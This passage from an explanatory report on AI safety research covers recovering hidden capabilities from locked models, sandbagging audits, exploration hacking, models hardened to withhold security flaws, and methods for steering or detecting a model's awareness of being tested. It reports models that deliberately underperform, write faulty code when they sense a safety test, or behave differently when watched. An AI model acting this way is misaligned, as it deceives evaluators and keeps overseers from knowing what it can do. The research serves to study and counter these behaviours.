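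Training has fixed how a locked model responds to its prompt, so adding demonstrations may only give it more text to respond to wrongly. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds. It can also work quickly, because the least likely tokens produce the largest updates in training, and locking has made good answers very unlikely.

### When success never occurs

Without good answers to imitate, a developer can use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt i gets the weight

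A_i = (score_i − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure 0. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so training favours the success. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the scores.

With 64 questions per training step and 16 attempts at each, the model makes 1,024 attempts per step. At a success rate of 1%, about ten succeed. At one in 10,000, there is about one success every ten steps, so learning starts slowly. At one in 100 million, the first success takes about 98,000 steps on average. The difficulty of finding successes to learn from is called the exploration problem. A behaviour that is rare by chance is often more common on some questions than others, so the model can start learning from those, but suppression can remove the behaviour from all questions.

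Greenblatt and colleagues repeatedly generated 640 answers and trained the locked model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code but much less on maths, where the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever found a correct solution.

Training can also make a model resist reinforcement learning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to write faulty code when its prompt contained signs of a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of checks normally and about 20% when those signs were present. Reinforcement learning restored the scores of a version lightly trained to do this, but those of a more thoroughly trained version did not improve. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions restored both, in about 80 steps for the lightly trained version and 100 for the other.

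A smaller Qwen model had written those solutions, and the researchers kept only the good ones. Filtering can therefore help avoid the limit that weak examples place on performance. If a weaker model is right 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts yield about 300 correct pairs. But someone must be able to check the answers, and the correct ones may cover only the easier problems.

Ryd and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of training. They first fine-tuned locked models on a weak model's answers, then used reinforcement learning with the weak model as the judge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this recovered almost all the hidden performance. Presumably the fine-tuning made the models succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them further.

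### Models that underperform deliberately

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It matters most when the test is for dangerous abilities, because a developer could release a model without realising what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which had learned to imitate a weaker model on some tasks. Another team had to identify those two. Using mainly prompts and transcripts, it classified only one of the five models correctly. When fine-tuning was allowed, it classified two correctly.

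Prompting failed because some prompts also improved the honest models, sometimes more than the sandbagging ones. Fine-tuning on one correct solution to a task restored the performance of both sandbagging models on that task. But the team trained on this solution many times and kept the version that did best on the evaluation, so the evaluation questions also served as examples.

Whether training on one task improved performance on another depended on how widely the model sandbagged. The model that underperformed on many tasks improved by 17 points on security puzzles after training on a single science question. The other model underperformed only on the security puzzles, and training it on different tasks did not help. In an experiment after the game, training it on one solved puzzle raised its score by about 35 points. Its password raised the score by only 13 points, so most of the gain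 from training was probably ordinary improvement rather than ability the model had been withholding.

Honest models sometimes improved by ten points or more too, so a gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether there was any.

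### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

A password lock is a simple rule added to a finished model, so a few examples may be enough to remove it. A habit learned over a long training run might be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it by fine-tuning. The number was still small, but these models had only 18 million weights.

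Real sandbagging might also be more adaptable. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about why it is underperforming might resist attempts to restore its abilities. Jang and colleagues found that some leading models reason about holding back during training when given enough information about it.

Finke and colleagues responded by building a harder test. Their model looks for security flaws in code and withholds those that a weaker model would miss. They trained it to keep withholding them under repeated prompting and further fine-tuning. The table shows how often three models reported the hard-to-find flaws.

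| Test | Original model | Password-locked | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of prompting | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| 64 training steps on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Two training steps on a weaker model's answers | 24% | 61% | 8% |

Unrelated training brought the password-locked model level with the original, so it seems to have removed the lock completely. But the training also more than halved the original model's score. A developer who saw only the 31% score would greatly underestimate what the model could do before training.

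The hardened model went much longer without showing the behaviour, but after 512 steps of unrelated training it reported 40% of the hard flaws. With more training, its answers became incoherent. The behaviour also appeared soon after the second step of training on the weaker model's answers. The hardened model's developers knew most of the tests in advance, so the results show what deliberate hardening can achieve rather than what ordinary training is likely to produce.

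There is also evidence from models that were not built to test suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on little data undid much of a model's safety training, and CLAS changed refusals with ten completions and some labelled prompts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive facts. The objection seems right about the exact numbers, so a developer should treat counts from password-locked models as minimums. It is less convincing as a reason to expect fine-tuning to fail, because suppression also broke down in the safety-trained models and the hardened model.

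### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Sometimes being tested triggers a change in a model's behaviour. If a model recognises all 30,000 trials as tests and behaves differently in them, finding no unwanted behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Several groups have therefore tried to steer models to act as if they are not being tested.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, collected passages in which three models' written reasoning did or did not mention being tested. They trained a classifier on the passages and subtracted its direction from selected weights. This changes the weights slightly, so it is not steering in the strict sense. The table shows the results of steering away from test awareness, and its last column covers harmful requests that name real organisations.

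| Model | Labelled passages per class | Reasoning that mentions a test | Harmful tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 495 | 18% → 1% | 36% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 376 | 23% → 6% | 20% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 215 | 12% → 1% | 12% → 9% |

A few hundred labelled passages were enough to remove most mentions of testing, but harmful behaviour doubled in Qwen3 and fell slightly in the other models. One explanation is that Qwen3 had been behaving better because it recognised the tests. Another, raised in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), is that the steering direction may overlap with the directions that produce refusals. In that case, steering could weaken refusals directly, and the increase would be a side effect rather than the model's true behaviour.

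Awareness of being tested also takes different forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. Steering could therefore reduce the total number of times a model mentions being tested without changing the number of mentions that affect safety.

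A sentence in the prompt can work better than a steering vector. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. On MMLU questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers. The best steering vector reduced this to 90.6%, while telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%. Telling the model that it was in deployment only reduced it to 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still face a test. The model had been trained on about 164,000 documents that described the symbol as a response to evaluations, so the statement that this was not an evaluation may have suppressed the symbol without changing whether the model took the prompt to be a test.

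A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to detect when the model doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. Across four test sets, their best classifier had a median score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best method of any kind scored 0.72. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests that the model mentioned unprompted as being tests fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.
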